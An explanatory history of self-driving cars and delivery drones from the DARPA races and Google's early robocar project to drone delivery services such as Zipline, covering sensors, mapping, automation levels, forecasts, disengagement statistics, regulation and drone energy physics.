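# Self-driving cars and delivery drones: how they went from speculation to service, 2010 to 2026

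## Robot cars and small drones around 2010

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computer steers, accelerates and brakes, using sensors and usually a stored map. A delivery drone is a small aircraft with no pilot aboard that carries a parcel, a meal or a medical sample. Engineers had worked on both for decades by 2010, but nobody could yet buy a ride in a self-driving car or have a meal delivered by drone. By late 2026 driverless taxis, with nobody inside who could take over the driving, were giving more than half a million rides a week in the United States, and drones were delivering in parts of many American metropolitan areas. Both still made up a tiny share of travel and freight.

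### Why driving looked too hard for a computer

In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), a paper adapted from their 2004 book, the economists Levy and Murnane argued for leaving driving to people. They held that a computer can take over a task only if people can put the relevant information into a form the machine can use and write the processing down as rules. The rules may be deductive (if the card number matches a reservation, print the boarding pass) or inductive, meaning a statistical formula fitted to past cases, like the software that scored mortgage applications on fourteen items.

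Levy and Murnane used a truck driver turning left against traffic as an example of a task that was hard to computerize for two reasons. The driver takes in the sights and sounds of the street and the feel of the brake pedal and the wheel, and it was hard to see how to feed all that to a computer. Even with that information, nobody could state the rules, because drivers know how to make the turn without being able to explain it, much as people know how to ride a bicycle. They put the left turn in their hardest column, next to writing a legal brief.

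They did qualify this with "at least today". They also counted neural networks (statistical models whose settings a computer adjusts to fit examples) among the inductive rules, so they had considered machine learning but thought this task lay beyond it. To get round the difficulty, they repeated Herbert Simon's suggestion, from a 1960 essay, of standardising the situation until little ambiguity is left. Builders of self-driving cars would rely heavily on this approach.

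The record up to 2010 gave pessimists plenty of support. The roboticist Rodney Brooks helped test a self-driving cart at Stanford University in 1979. As Brooks (2023) remembers it in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, the cart took nine pictures, computed for fifteen minutes and then rolled one metre. In the short history *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson, an engineer who raced for Carnegie Mellon University and then joined Google, describes vehicles that by 1997 had covered thousands of miles with a neural network for lane-keeping and an early forward radar. After a highway demonstration that year, though, research money moved to the military, and carmakers slowly turned the components into driver aids.

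### The DARPA races

The Pentagon revived work on robot cars. Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, judged that a prize would bring in new people faster and more cheaply than anything else. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, with nobody aboard and a time limit of ten hours.

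DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists fifteen vehicles that qualified for the event on 13 March 2004. Two withdrew and four failed in or near the start area: one locked its brakes, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. Of the nine that left the start area, one flipped at its first right-angle turn, one got tangled in wire, and one stopped on a steep hill because its software applied too little throttle. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, but after 7.4 miles it left the road on a mountain switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth.

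The next race was held nineteen months later, in October 2005. DARPA (2006) told Congress that 23 vehicles started the new 132-mile desert course and five finished it, four of them within ten hours. The fifth, a huge Oshkosh truck, spent the night in the desert with its engine running because DARPA's crew could not follow it safely after dark. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford, won the prize, by then $2 million, in 6 hours 53 minutes, at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. DARPA concluded that every vehicle in the race had been mechanically capable of finishing and that the teams had been competing on software.

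One piece of Stanley's software bears directly on the economists' argument, because it learned to recognise drivable ground without anyone on the team having to write down what a desert road looks like. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, describes it in *Toward Robotic Cars*. Stanley's lasers reached only about 26 metres. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels some 5 metres in the 300 milliseconds that the software needed to react, and then another 32 metres before it stops, assuming it brakes at half the force of gravity on dirt. It would therefore hit an obstacle that the lasers detected in its path. To see farther, the team used the colour and texture of the ground just ahead, which the lasers had shown to be drivable, to train the camera software to find similar ground in the distance. The software repeated this ten times a second and extended the car's view to as much as 200 metres.

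The desert races had no moving traffic. Urmson points out that officials paused Stanley's main rival before Stanley overtook it. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic, in a mock city on a closed air base in Victorville, California. DARPA cut 89 applicants to 11 finalists and sent them out among thirty Ford Tauruses driven by professionals. The robots had to cover 60 miles, merging, parking and taking turns at four-way stops under California's traffic rules. Each team received its list of checkpoints five minutes before the start. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reported $1 million for Stanford's Junior in second place and $500,000 for Virginia Tech's Odin in third.

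DARPA has published conflicting accounts of the finish. According to its page from the time, Junior crossed the line a minute before Boss, but its current page lists Boss as finishing first by nineteen minutes. The robots started one by one, so the nineteen minutes may be the difference in their running times.

Six robots finishing in traffic was a real achievement, but the mock city was more forgiving than ordinary roads. It had no traffic lights, and a chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed every robot. Thrun wrote that the races were far simpler than everyday driving and the systems "still far too unreliable for practical use". He worried most about changes that rarely happen on any one stretch of road, such as a new lane layout or a construction zone, none of which the races had tested. This is the rare-event problem, often called "the long tail". Each unusual situation is rare,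 but there are so many kinds that a car driving all day keeps meeting them.

### Google's project

Google hired many of the racers. It began its own project in January 2009 with Thrun in charge, and Carnegie Mellon (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university on a team of about fifteen. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers to have a car drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, according to *In the driver's seat* (2020), a retrospective by Waymo, the company the project later became. The team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010.

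The public learned of Google's self-driving cars on 9 October 2010. By then the cars had driven 140,000 miles, "without much human intervention" in the words of Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010), and always with a backup driver behind the wheel. Templeton's *Google Robocars* noted that they drove on ordinary streets, among cyclists and pedestrians. In 2011, Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* described the fleet as six Toyota Priuses and one Audi with off-the-shelf sensors. The fleet's only reported incident occurred when a human driver rear-ended a test car.

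A rule of thumb in statistics puts the 95 per cent upper limit on a failure rate, after n trials with no failures, at 3/n. Even if the team had completed the thousand miles of Page and Brin's challenge on the first attempt with no failures, the result would have been consistent with a rate as high as one failure every 330 miles or so. Americans drove roughly three trillion miles a year at the time, and more than 30,000 of them died on the roads each year, which makes about one death per hundred million miles. Google's 140,000 miles showed that the cars could drive in real traffic, but at about a seven-hundredth of the distance per death, they gave almost no evidence about whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

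### How the car drove

The software had to work out what was around the car, choose a path, and move the wheel and pedals to follow it. Edge (2013), in *ELC*, wrote up a talk by Andrew Chatham, who had worked on the Google car since 2009. Thrun's article covers the Stanford cars that led to the Google car.

The most conspicuous sensor was the lidar, which sat in a spinning housing on the roof. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, and half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. MIT Technology Review put the range of Google's unit at about 70 metres, a distance from which an echo returns in under half a microsecond. The design came out of the Urban Challenge. Its 64 lasers turned ten times a second, and each turn produced about 100,000 points accurate to 5 centimetres. Each unit cost around $75,000, and rain degraded its performance.

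Radar is coarser but has a longer range and can detect a vehicle hidden behind another one. It also measures speed directly, from the shift in frequency of the returning wave. Chatham said that the general problem of computer vision was unsolved, but that the car did not need a solution because it used cameras only for things like traffic lights, which have known shapes and appear in predictable places.

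Those places came from a map. Before the car drove itself anywhere, people had driven the same roads to collect the data, according to The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010). The map recorded the surface and its height at a resolution of 10 centimetres, with the lanes and their logic on top. Chatham called it "virtual infrastructure". He thought the alternative, putting the intelligence into the road, would never start because nobody builds expensive smart roads for cars that do not exist. Brooks still disagrees. He thinks self-driving cars could have come much sooner if governments and companies had been willing to instrument the roads. The map removed a great deal of ambiguity before the drive began, which was the job Simon had described in 1960.

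A map helps only if the car's computer can locate the car on it. Chatham called satellite positioning alone "awful". It was 5 metres off on a good day and up to 30 metres otherwise, and an American highway lane is under 4 metres wide. So the software first combined the satellite fix with readings from the wheels and gyroscopes, using a Kalman filter, a standard method that weights each source by how uncertain it is. It then compared the laser reflections with the map. Paint reflects infrared light differently from asphalt, so lane markings show up in the strength of the reflections even though they are flat. On Junior, this comparison cut the error from about a metre to a few centimetres.

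To detect things that were not on the map, Junior's software divided the surroundings into a grid and marked each cell as free or occupied. If a cell was free in one laser scan and occupied in the next, something had probably moved there. The software grouped these changes into objects, tracked each one, and used the map to predict where it would go, since a car in a turning lane will most likely turn. According to Urmson, Google's version also used hundreds of thousands of miles of recorded driving to learn how other road users behave.

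Junior planned its route by computing the driving time to the goal from every point on the map. The shortest time from a junction is the smallest total, across its exits, of the time to the next junction plus the shortest time from there, so the software could fill in the whole map by working backwards from the destination. To plan the next few seconds, it generated many slightly different paths, scored each for risk of collision and for straying from the middle of the lane, and took the best. If traffic blocked the way until a timer ran out, the software gradually permitted more unusual moves, up to a five-point turn.

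In the last step, a controller compared the car's actual position with the chosen path many times a second and corrected the steering in proportion to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. On Google's car, a separate, very simple computer with no operating system controlled the brakes, steering and accelerator.

To turn left across traffic, a robot car measures the position and speed of each oncoming car with lidar and radar, uses its map to find the lanes those cars will probably follow, and waits until some path across has enough clearance. An oncoming car 70 metres away at 40 miles an hour arrives in under four seconds, about as long as the turn takes, so lidar alone is barely enough and radar's longer range matters. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down what a driver does at that moment. Engineers instead divided the turn into many smaller problems,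 most of which they could solve by measurement or by fitting models to data.

Some parts of driving were harder to break down. Chatham said nobody follows the rules at a four-way stop, so the car had to learn to edge forward and see whether the others would let it go. The team had not yet tried snow when he spoke. If dirt blocked a sensor, the plan was to hand control back to the person in the driving seat, which would work only if someone was sitting there and paying attention.

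### Levels of automation and stages of use

The now standard scale of automation mostly measures whether anyone has to pay attention. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first published it in 2014.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
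| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within set limits, and brings itself to a safe stop if it must | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The big step is from Level 2 to the levels above it. A Level 2 car may seem to drive itself for an hour, but the person is still responsible for noticing when it goes wrong. Urmson thought the carmakers were heading for this kind of system and Google for one that needed only a destination. He wrote that the carmakers' approach needed less advanced technology, but that drivers stop paying attention and lose their skills.

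A Level 4 system may drive itself only within a set operating area and conditions, meaning certain places, roads, speeds and weather (engineers call this the "operational design domain"). A system that works only in one suburb in dry weather can be Level 4. A safety driver is an employee in the car who watches the system and takes over when needed. A robotaxi carries paying passengers and drives itself, with or without a safety driver. In remote assistance, staff at a distance advise a vehicle that is stuck or can't determine how to proceed, usually without steering it. DARPA's races allowed neither a driver nor remote control.

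Much confusion about progress comes from mixing up four stages of use. In a demonstration, a machine does the task at least once under conditions chosen by its makers or the organisers, as in Victorville. A trial is repeated operation in ordinary surroundings, with precautions, in order to learn, as in Google's 140,000 miles. A paid service has customers who depend on it. In common use, people use the technology for a large share of the trips it could serve, and the spread from first to common use is called diffusion. By 2010 the racing robots had run with nobody aboard only on closed courses, and Google's cars had run on open roads only with somebody at the wheel, so nobody yet offered a driverless service on open roads.

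### What made small drones possible

Small drones were at an earlier stage than robot cars in 2010, but their parts had become cheap all at once, largely thanks to other industries. The typical machine was a quadcopter, with four fixed propellers, two turning clockwise and two anticlockwise. Speeding up the rear pair tilts it forward, and speeding up the clockwise pair makes it swivel. It doesn't need a helicopter's complicated rotor linkage, but it is unstable, and no human pilot could correct four motors quickly enough by hand. A computer has to adjust them hundreds of times a second, using measurements of the aircraft's orientation.

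Makers of phones and game controllers bought tiny silicon motion sensors in such large numbers that the price fell to a few dollars, which also made the sensors affordable for small drones. A gyroscope measures rotation, but small errors add up: one that reads half a degree per second too high will be 30 degrees off after a minute. An accelerometer gives the direction of gravity without drifting, but every jolt disturbs it. Autopilots therefore combine the two. A common formula sets the new angle to 0.98 × (old angle + rotation rate × time step) + 0.02 × (angle from the accelerometer), which relies mostly on the gyroscope from moment to moment and uses the accelerometer to correct drift over time.

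Satellite receivers fell as sharply in price after the US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000. An error of 5 metres is too large for keeping a car in its lane but tolerable for a drone in open sky. Lithium-polymer batteries held at least twice as much energy per kilogram as the nickel-cadmium packs that model-makers had used before, and could release it fast enough for take-off, though hovering still drained a pack in about 15 minutes. Brushless motors switch the current electronically instead of through rubbing contacts, so they waste less power, hardly wear, and change speed quickly enough to balance a drone.

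Hobbyists supplied much of the software for small drones. The French project Paparazzi had published an open-source autopilot since 2003. ArduPilot followed in 2009 from the online community DIY Drones, and ran on a cheap hobby circuit board. Anyone could copy and improve the code, so a student could start from a working autopilot. In 2010 the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone, a $299 quadcopter that people flew from an iPhone.

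### What American law allowed

US states license drivers, but around 2010 none had written rules for cars driven by computers. Google tested its cars with a person at the wheel and began lobbying Nevada to become the first state to legalise self-driving cars on public roads. By early 2013 Nevada, California and Florida had legalised them.

Aviation law was much stricter. The Federal Aviation Administration, which controls US airspace, announced in 2007 that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft there without specific authority. Hobbyists could carry on under voluntary guidance from 1981, which asked them to stay below 400 feet and away from airports. Police forces and public universities could apply for permission case by case. A company could not legally fly a quadcopter for money, even where a hobbyist could fly the same one for fun. It could get an experimental certificate for research,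 training or showing its aircraft to buyers, but that certificate forbade carrying goods for hire.

Even without that ban, delivery would have been held back by a decades-old rule that pilots must look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. A person on the ground can do this for a drone within sight, but a pilot limited to that range can serve only a few streets. A delivery business therefore has to fly beyond the pilot's visual line of sight, where the drone needs another way to notice aircraft and keep clear of them. Engineers call this detect and avoid. In 2010 no small drone had an approved detect-and-avoid system. The FAA's first general rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, took effect in 2016.

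## Predictions and investment in self-driving cars, 2011 to 2017

After Google showed its cars in 2010, executives across the industry began to predict the year when cars would drive themselves. Driverless Future, a website that follows the industry, has 26 forecasts made from September 2012 to October 2017 in its running list, *Autonomous car forecasts*. Four of the eleven forecasts from 2012 to 2014 gave a year no later than 2021, compared with thirteen of the fifteen from 2015 to 2017. Such a list favours bold announcements, because those make the news, but it shows how quickly it became normal for companies to give a date around 2020.

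The table gives the best-known predictions and the occasion for each.

| Who | Occasion | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun, Stanford | Conference speech, February 2007 | Driverless cars on the highway, far more reliable than people | 2030 |
| Sergey Brin, Google | Signing of California's law, September 2012 | Rides for the general public | Within about five years |
| Baidu | Company announcement, December 2015 | Public rides in driverless vehicles, then mass production | 2018, then 2020 |
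| Elon Musk, Tesla | Interview, December 2015 | A car that drives itself on any road in any conditions, more safely than a person | About the end of 2017, with regulators a year or more behind |
| Richard Holman, General Motors (GM) | Conference in Detroit, May 2016 | Self-driving cars on the road, as the view of most of the industry | 2020 or sooner |
| Mark Fields, Ford | Company announcement, August 2016 | A Level 4 car without steering wheel or pedals for ride services, with sales to consumers later | 2021 |
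| John Zimmer, Lyft | Own essay, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 |
| GM | Company plan, 2018 | A fleet without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 |

Reports from the California signing differed on when Brin expected self-driving cars to be available. The Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted him as saying that you could count the years "on one hand". Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that he expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade, and Driverless Future interpreted his remarks as predicting a car on the market by 2018. Brin had said that Google employees would try the cars within a year and the public "several years after that", which is consistent with all three reports.

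Musk made the broadest promise. In 2015 he said Tesla vehicles would drive themselves in two years, though only fifteen months earlier he had expected the technology to take five or six (Korosec, 2015). A few weeks later, he tweeted that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York (reprinted in Fortune, 2016).

Baidu, China's largest search company, was vaguer about the vehicle. Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015) described cars, while the Reuters report in The Star, *China's Baidu says to develop self-driving buses within three years* (2015), specified buses. Nine months later, Baidu's finance chief told Fortune (2016) that the company wanted to commercialise its vehicle in three years and mass-produce it in five, so both dates had slipped by most of a year. GM's Holman was describing what others in the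 industry thought. The Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019) reported GM's firmer plan, for 2019, but GM had dropped the plan by then.

Ford and Lyft promised taxi services, a much more limited goal than Musk's car. Ford's press release, which Electrek (2016) reprinted, specified a Level 4 vehicle, and Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that private buyers would have to wait. According to Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*, the Ford would drive itself only where the company kept very detailed street maps. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer promised that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides "across the country", but Quartz also quoted his "long list of restrictions" on speed, weather and intersections. Lyft's self-driving cars did not carry most of its passengers within five years,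 and it is hard to see how a fleet that avoided rain and difficult intersections could have.

### Why people believed them

Computer vision changed soon after Andrew Chatham of Google called it an unsolved problem. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Their program was a deep neural network, which has many layers, each combining the numbers from the layer before it. The early layers come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to shapes like wheels or faces.

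The network learns those detectors from more than a million labelled photographs, without anyone designing them by hand. For each photograph, the computer compares the network's answer with the correct label, calculates how much each of the network's millions of settings contributed to the error, and shifts every setting slightly to reduce the error. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. The Toronto network was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. By 2015 Microsoft had cut the winning error rate to 3.6 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a person who had practised the task.

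For driving, this meant that engineers could train a computer to recognise pedestrians from a large number of labelled pictures instead of describing what a pedestrian looks like. But the contest only required software to identify what a still photograph showed. A car's software has to find every relevant object in a moving scene, estimate its distance and predict what it will do next. An error rate of a few per cent is also too high for a car that passes a thousand people a day. Checking an object repeatedly and using lidar correct many random mistakes, but not mistakes that occur because the network's training pictures included nothing like the object in front of the car.

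Musk told Korosec that recognising signs and pedestrians was relatively easy and that the hard part was the "8 billion corner cases of earth", his name for the rare-event problem. He thought it could be solved with data and the work of "thousands of people for two years". In October 2015 Tesla had released Autopilot, a driver aid that steered and changed lanes on highways, and the company was collecting data from every car that used it.

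Google's progress also seemed to be ahead of schedule. In the 2007 speech, reported in GPS Daily's *Robot-driven cars on roads by 2030* (2007), Thrun said that cars could drive about 100 miles before needing human help and would manage 1,000 by 2010 and up to a million by 2020. That is roughly a tenfold gain every three years, which implies 6,000 or 7,000 miles by the autumn of 2012. At the California signing, Brin gave a figure of "about 50,000 miles or so" without a safety-critical intervention. Anyone who extrapolated from there would have expected cars to reach a million miles well before 2020.

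In 2015 Google sent a blind man alone through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel. Fortune (2015), reporting on a ride in two prototypes, judged the software already superior in many ways to distracted, impatient human drivers. The crash record encouraged the investor Reid Hoffman, whose *Driving in the Networked Age* counted nearly two million miles of autonomous driving with eleven minor accidents, none caused by the cars. But Google's own total at the time included miles that its safety drivers had driven by hand, and the cars had driven themselves for only about a million. Even two million miles would have been far too few to show that the cars were safer than people. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, that would take some 300 million miles without a death.

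Thrun had earlier been careful about this. He suggested in an interview with Charlie Rose, summarised by Driverless Future, that the cars had not quite reached the level of an attentive human driver. By August 2013 he was telling Foreign Affairs that they went about 50,000 miles between "critical incidents", in which a person had to take over to prevent something bad, and that most of the team thought they drove better than the best human drivers. American drivers had about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. The car would therefore have matched an average driver only if no more than one in ten critical incidents would have ended in such a crash without a takeover, which nobody outside Google could check.

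### What disengagement counts measure

A disengagement occurs when the software stops driving and the person takes over. California's testing rules, in force from September 2014, required every company to report them once a year, and the press soon ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

The rules counted only takeovers in which the technology failed or safety required the driver to step in, so a driver who took the wheel at the end of a test run had nothing to report. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements. In 272 of them, the software detected a fault in itself and handed control to the driver. In the other 69, the driver judged it necessary to take over. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the driver, and concluded that it would have hit something in 13 of them.

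The same miles therefore give one event every 1,200 miles if one counts all the disengagements, every 6,100 miles if one counts the drivers' decisions, or every 33,000 miles if one counts the simulated collisions. Brin's figure of 50,000 miles in 2012 used the strictest kind of count, and he said the software then still required the person to take over in construction zones.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because each company chose its own roads and told its own drivers when to intervene. A fleet in quiet suburbs can have fewer disengagements per mile than a better one in central San Francisco, and a cautious safety driver can make software look worse than it is. The figures also excluded miles driven outside California. Google's cars drove about 5,100 miles per disengagement in 2016 and 5,600 in 2017, when the project was called Waymo. The counts can't show whether progress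 had stalled or the company was driving harder routes in California while moving easier miles to Arizona. They can show large changes within one fleet on similar roads, but not whether a car would be safe with nobody in it, since mistakes that the safety driver doesn't notice go unreported.

### The money

Google spent about $1.1 billion on its self-driving car project from 2009 to 2015. In March 2016 GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up about three years old, for a reported $500 million or more. In August Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up only months old, in a deal worth about $680 million. GM and Uber were both paying mainly for engineers. Otto's co-founder, Anthony Levandowski, had helped to start Google's project. In February 2017 Waymo, the company that project had become, sued Uber, alleging that he had taken thousands of confidential files with him. Uber settled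 a year later for stock worth about $245 million.

By then carmakers and technology companies were investing heavily. GM put $500 million into Lyft. Korosec's *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* (2016) reports that Ford invested $75 million in Velodyne, the maker of Google's early lidar. In 2017 Ford promised $1 billion over five years to a new company called Argo AI, and Intel agreed to pay about $15 billion for Mobileye, whose camera chips Tesla had used for Autopilot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* counted nearly three dozen companies working on self-driving cars in August 2016.

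The driver is the largest cost of a taxi ride, and a company that could remove the driver first might take over the whole business. Even a small chance of success could therefore justify a large bet, so these sums did not prove that the technology was close. Fear also played a part. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* quoted Max Warburton, an analyst who followed the carmakers, on executives who had heard "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs. Announcing a date close to everyone else's carried little risk for a carmaker and helped it hire.

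### The first rules

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011 and approved rules for testing them in February 2012. That May it issued the first American licence for a self-driving car, to a Google Prius, after a drive with Chris Urmson behind the wheel. California's law followed in September. Chea reported that it required a licensed driver in the seat as a backup and gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles until January 2015 to write detailed rules. A carmakers' association objected that the law did not protect a manufacturer if somebody else converted one of its cars.

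The testing rules of 2014 required companies to have a permit, trained safety drivers and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent, and to report every collision. Rules for public use were much harder to agree on. The department's draft of December 2015 excluded cars without a steering wheel and brake pedal, which ruled out the prototype Google had just built. Google complained that the draft put "a ceiling on the potential" of the technology. Musk, though optimistic about dates, told Korosec that the department was right for the time being because "the data is not yet there". He proposed that companies let the software run in "shadow mode", recording what it would have done while a person drove, until the statistics were clear.

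The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and the states regulate drivers, so a self-driving car falls under both sets of rules. In voluntary guidance issued in September 2016, the Department of Transportation asked companies to describe how they had dealt with fifteen subjects, including crash protection, cybersecurity, and where and under what conditions the car would operate. The department also adopted SAE's levels of automation in place of the government's own scale and urged the states to leave regulation of vehicle performance to the federal government.

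Binding federal standards were still written for cars with a human driver, a steering wheel and pedals, and a manufacturer could get an exemption for no more than 2,500 cars a year. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised that limit in steps to 100,000 and barred states from setting their own performance rules. A similar Senate bill, the AV START Act, cleared its committee in October, but several Democratic senators thought its safety provisions were too weak. The full Senate never voted on it, and both bills lapsed at the end of that Congress. Their failure mattered most to companies such as GM that wanted to remove the steering wheel. Waymo's Chrysler minivans kept theirs, so it needed no exemption, only a state that allowed cars to drive with no one in the driver's seat.

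### The sceptics

Many people doubted the dates at the time. In 2015 most car executives still thought a commercial self-driving car was at least a decade away, according to Fortune. In 2013 Robert Hartwig, who ran an insurance industry institute, had predicted a wait of fifteen to twenty years. John Leonard, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, admired Google but worried about "public misunderstanding of what has been accomplished", according to MIT News. Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated vehicles in California for decades, wrote in 2016 that a car that could drive itself in every situation would not arrive until 2075.

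Forecasters disagreed partly because they meant different things by a self-driving car. Mary Cummings of Duke University gave a range of 2032 to 2047 for a car that "operates by itself under all conditions, period", as Quartz reported. Her forecast was compatible with a Ford taxi running on a few mapped streets in 2021. Urmson, who had once hoped that his young son would never need a driving licence, said in 2016 that people read that self-driving cars would take three years or thirty, and that "it's a bit of both".

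In a 2017 report that Gizmodo later called remarkably prescient, the consulting firm McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles to appear within five years in particular places and for particular uses. McKinsey thought the technology was already good enough to test in limited situations, but that validating it could take years because the cars would first have to encounter many uncommon situations.

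## Delivery drones from the first announcement to 2024

On 1 December 2013, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, showed the television interviewer Charlie Rose several eight-rotor delivery drones. Bezos said they could carry parcels of up to five pounds, which covered 86 per cent of the items Amazon delivered, to homes within ten miles of a warehouse in half an hour. He thought the service could not start before 2015, the earliest date for rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and added, "could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so" (CBS News, *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future*, 2013).

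Later accounts make Amazon's 2013 drone delivery announcement sound more cautious than it was. In *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, Bishop (2026) writes that Bezos put delivery at least four or five years away. Amazon's own statement at the time said only that it would take "some number of years" (The Washington Times, 2013). Four or five years would have meant 2017 or 2018, but Amazon did not begin delivering to American customers by drone until December 2022.

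### The energy a drone needs

A multicopter stays up by pushing air downwards. Suppose its rotors sweep a total area A and draw air through at speed v. Each second they move a mass of air ρAv, where ρ is the density of air, and that air speeds up to 2v once it is well below the drone. The thrust equals the momentum the air gains each second, which is 2ρAv². In a hover the thrust must match the drone's weight, mg, so v is √(mg/(2ρA)). Multiplying the thrust by v gives the least power that can hold the drone up:

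P = √((mg)³ / (2ρA))

To hover, a 5 kg drone with 0.5 square metres of rotor area has to push air through its rotors at 6.3 metres a second, which takes about 310 watts. Propellers and motors also waste a good part of the battery's power. Stolaroff, Samaras and colleagues measured a small quadcopter over 1,073 stretches of flight and found it about 50 per cent efficient at low speed and 70 per cent at higher speed (*Energy use and life cycle greenhouse gas emissions of drones*, 2018). At 60 per cent efficiency, the 5 kg drone draws about 520 watts, so a 250 watt-hour battery lasts about 29 minutes.

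Operators can't plan deliveries that use all 29 minutes of flight time. Stolaroff and colleagues assumed that only 80 per cent of the battery's charge was usable and that the drone would keep a sixth of that in reserve, which leaves about 19 minutes. At 10 metres a second, the speed in their calculations, the drone could deliver to a customer up to 5.8 km away and return.

For *Drone flight data reveal energy and greenhouse gas emissions savings*, Rodrigues, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) flew a quadcopter 188 times. Its power use barely changed between 4 and 12 metres a second, so flying faster within that range saves energy because the drone spends less time in the air. A formula based on hover power predicted the energy used in flights held back for testing with an average error of 2.1 per cent. Delivering a half-kilogram parcel 2 km away took about 74 watt-hours, and the two climbs to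 100 metres and two descents used 36 per cent of it.

A bigger battery extends the flight only up to a point, because the power needed grows faster than the weight. Doubling the weight multiplies the power by 2.8. By this relationship, adding more battery shortens the flight once the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone. Stolaroff and colleagues put the practical range of multicopters at about 4 km, a quarter of the ten miles that Bezos had described. They estimated that with a range of 3.5 km, a company would need about 112 warehouses or relay stations to cover the San Francisco Bay Area.

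Wings extend a drone's range because moving a lot of air slowly takes less energy than moving a little air fast. A wing travelling forward deflects a wide stream of air slightly downwards, and the motor only has to overcome drag. The ideal energy per metre is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio. *Energy-Efficient Drone Logistics for Last-Mile Delivery* (2026) puts this ratio as low as 1 for multicopters. A small aeroplane might reach 10. At 60 per cent efficiency, a 5 kg aeroplane with that ratio would fly about 110 km on 250 watt-hours, while the multicopter would fly about 17 km at 10 metres a second. Neither figure allows for a reserve.

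Stolaroff and colleagues measured a smaller advantage. Their fixed-wing drone used about half as much energy per kilometre as a quadcopter with a similar payload, but it was much larger, with a wingspan of 1.9 metres, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover above a doorstep. Hybrids take off and hover on rotors and cruise on wings, but they must carry motors strong enough to lift their full weight. Amazon chose a hybrid, and so did Wing, the drone company of Google's parent, Alphabet.

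### Getting the parcel to the ground

The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) lists the drones that American delivery companies have used. These five show the range of designs.

| Drone | Lift in cruise | Full weight | Largest parcel | Cruising speed | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Hummingbird 7000 | Wings | 6.4 kg | 1.0 kg | 59 mph | Tether, from 7 m |
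| Matternet M2, flown by UPS | Rotors | 13 kg | 2.0 kg | 36 mph | Lands |
| Flytrex FTX-M600P | Rotors | 15 kg | 3.0 kg | 35 mph | Tether, from 25 m |
| DroneUp Prism V2 | Rotors | 25 kg | 4.5 kg | 31 mph | Tether, from 24 to 37 m |
| Amazon MK27-2 | Wings | 42 kg | 2.2 kg | 60 mph | Drops the parcel from 4 m |

Most companies use a tether. The drone hovers, lowers the parcel on a cable and releases the parcel, which keeps the propellers well away from people, pets and washing lines. The 5 kg drone in the example uses about 9 watt-hours per minute of hovering, or 3 to 4 per cent of its battery. The cable can also snag, so the drone needs a way to release it.

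A parachute suits a fixed-wing drone, which drops the box in flight and turns for home without using energy on a hover or a second climb. But wind carries parachutes sideways, so the recipient needs open ground and someone to keep it clear, which a rural hospital usually has and a suburban garden may not. Landing is the gentlest method, and it lets the drone take something back, such as laboratory samples. But it adds a full descent and climb. It also brings the propellers down to where people walk, so it works best at a fixed pad with restricted access. Amazon's MK27-2 came down to 4 metres and released its parcel, which hit the ground at about 20 miles an hour, too hard for fragile goods.

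### Zipline in Rwanda

The first national drone delivery service began in Rwanda in October 2016, when Zipline, a Californian start-up, started flying blood to hospitals under a contract with the government. A catapult launched a battery-powered aeroplane, which dropped an insulated box by parachute and returned to its base, where a cable caught it by the tail. According to *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle in the Logistics of Pandemic Vaccination*, the aeroplane could carry 1.5 kg of blood on a round trip of up to 150 km, and Zipline had made more than 18,000 such flights by August 2019.

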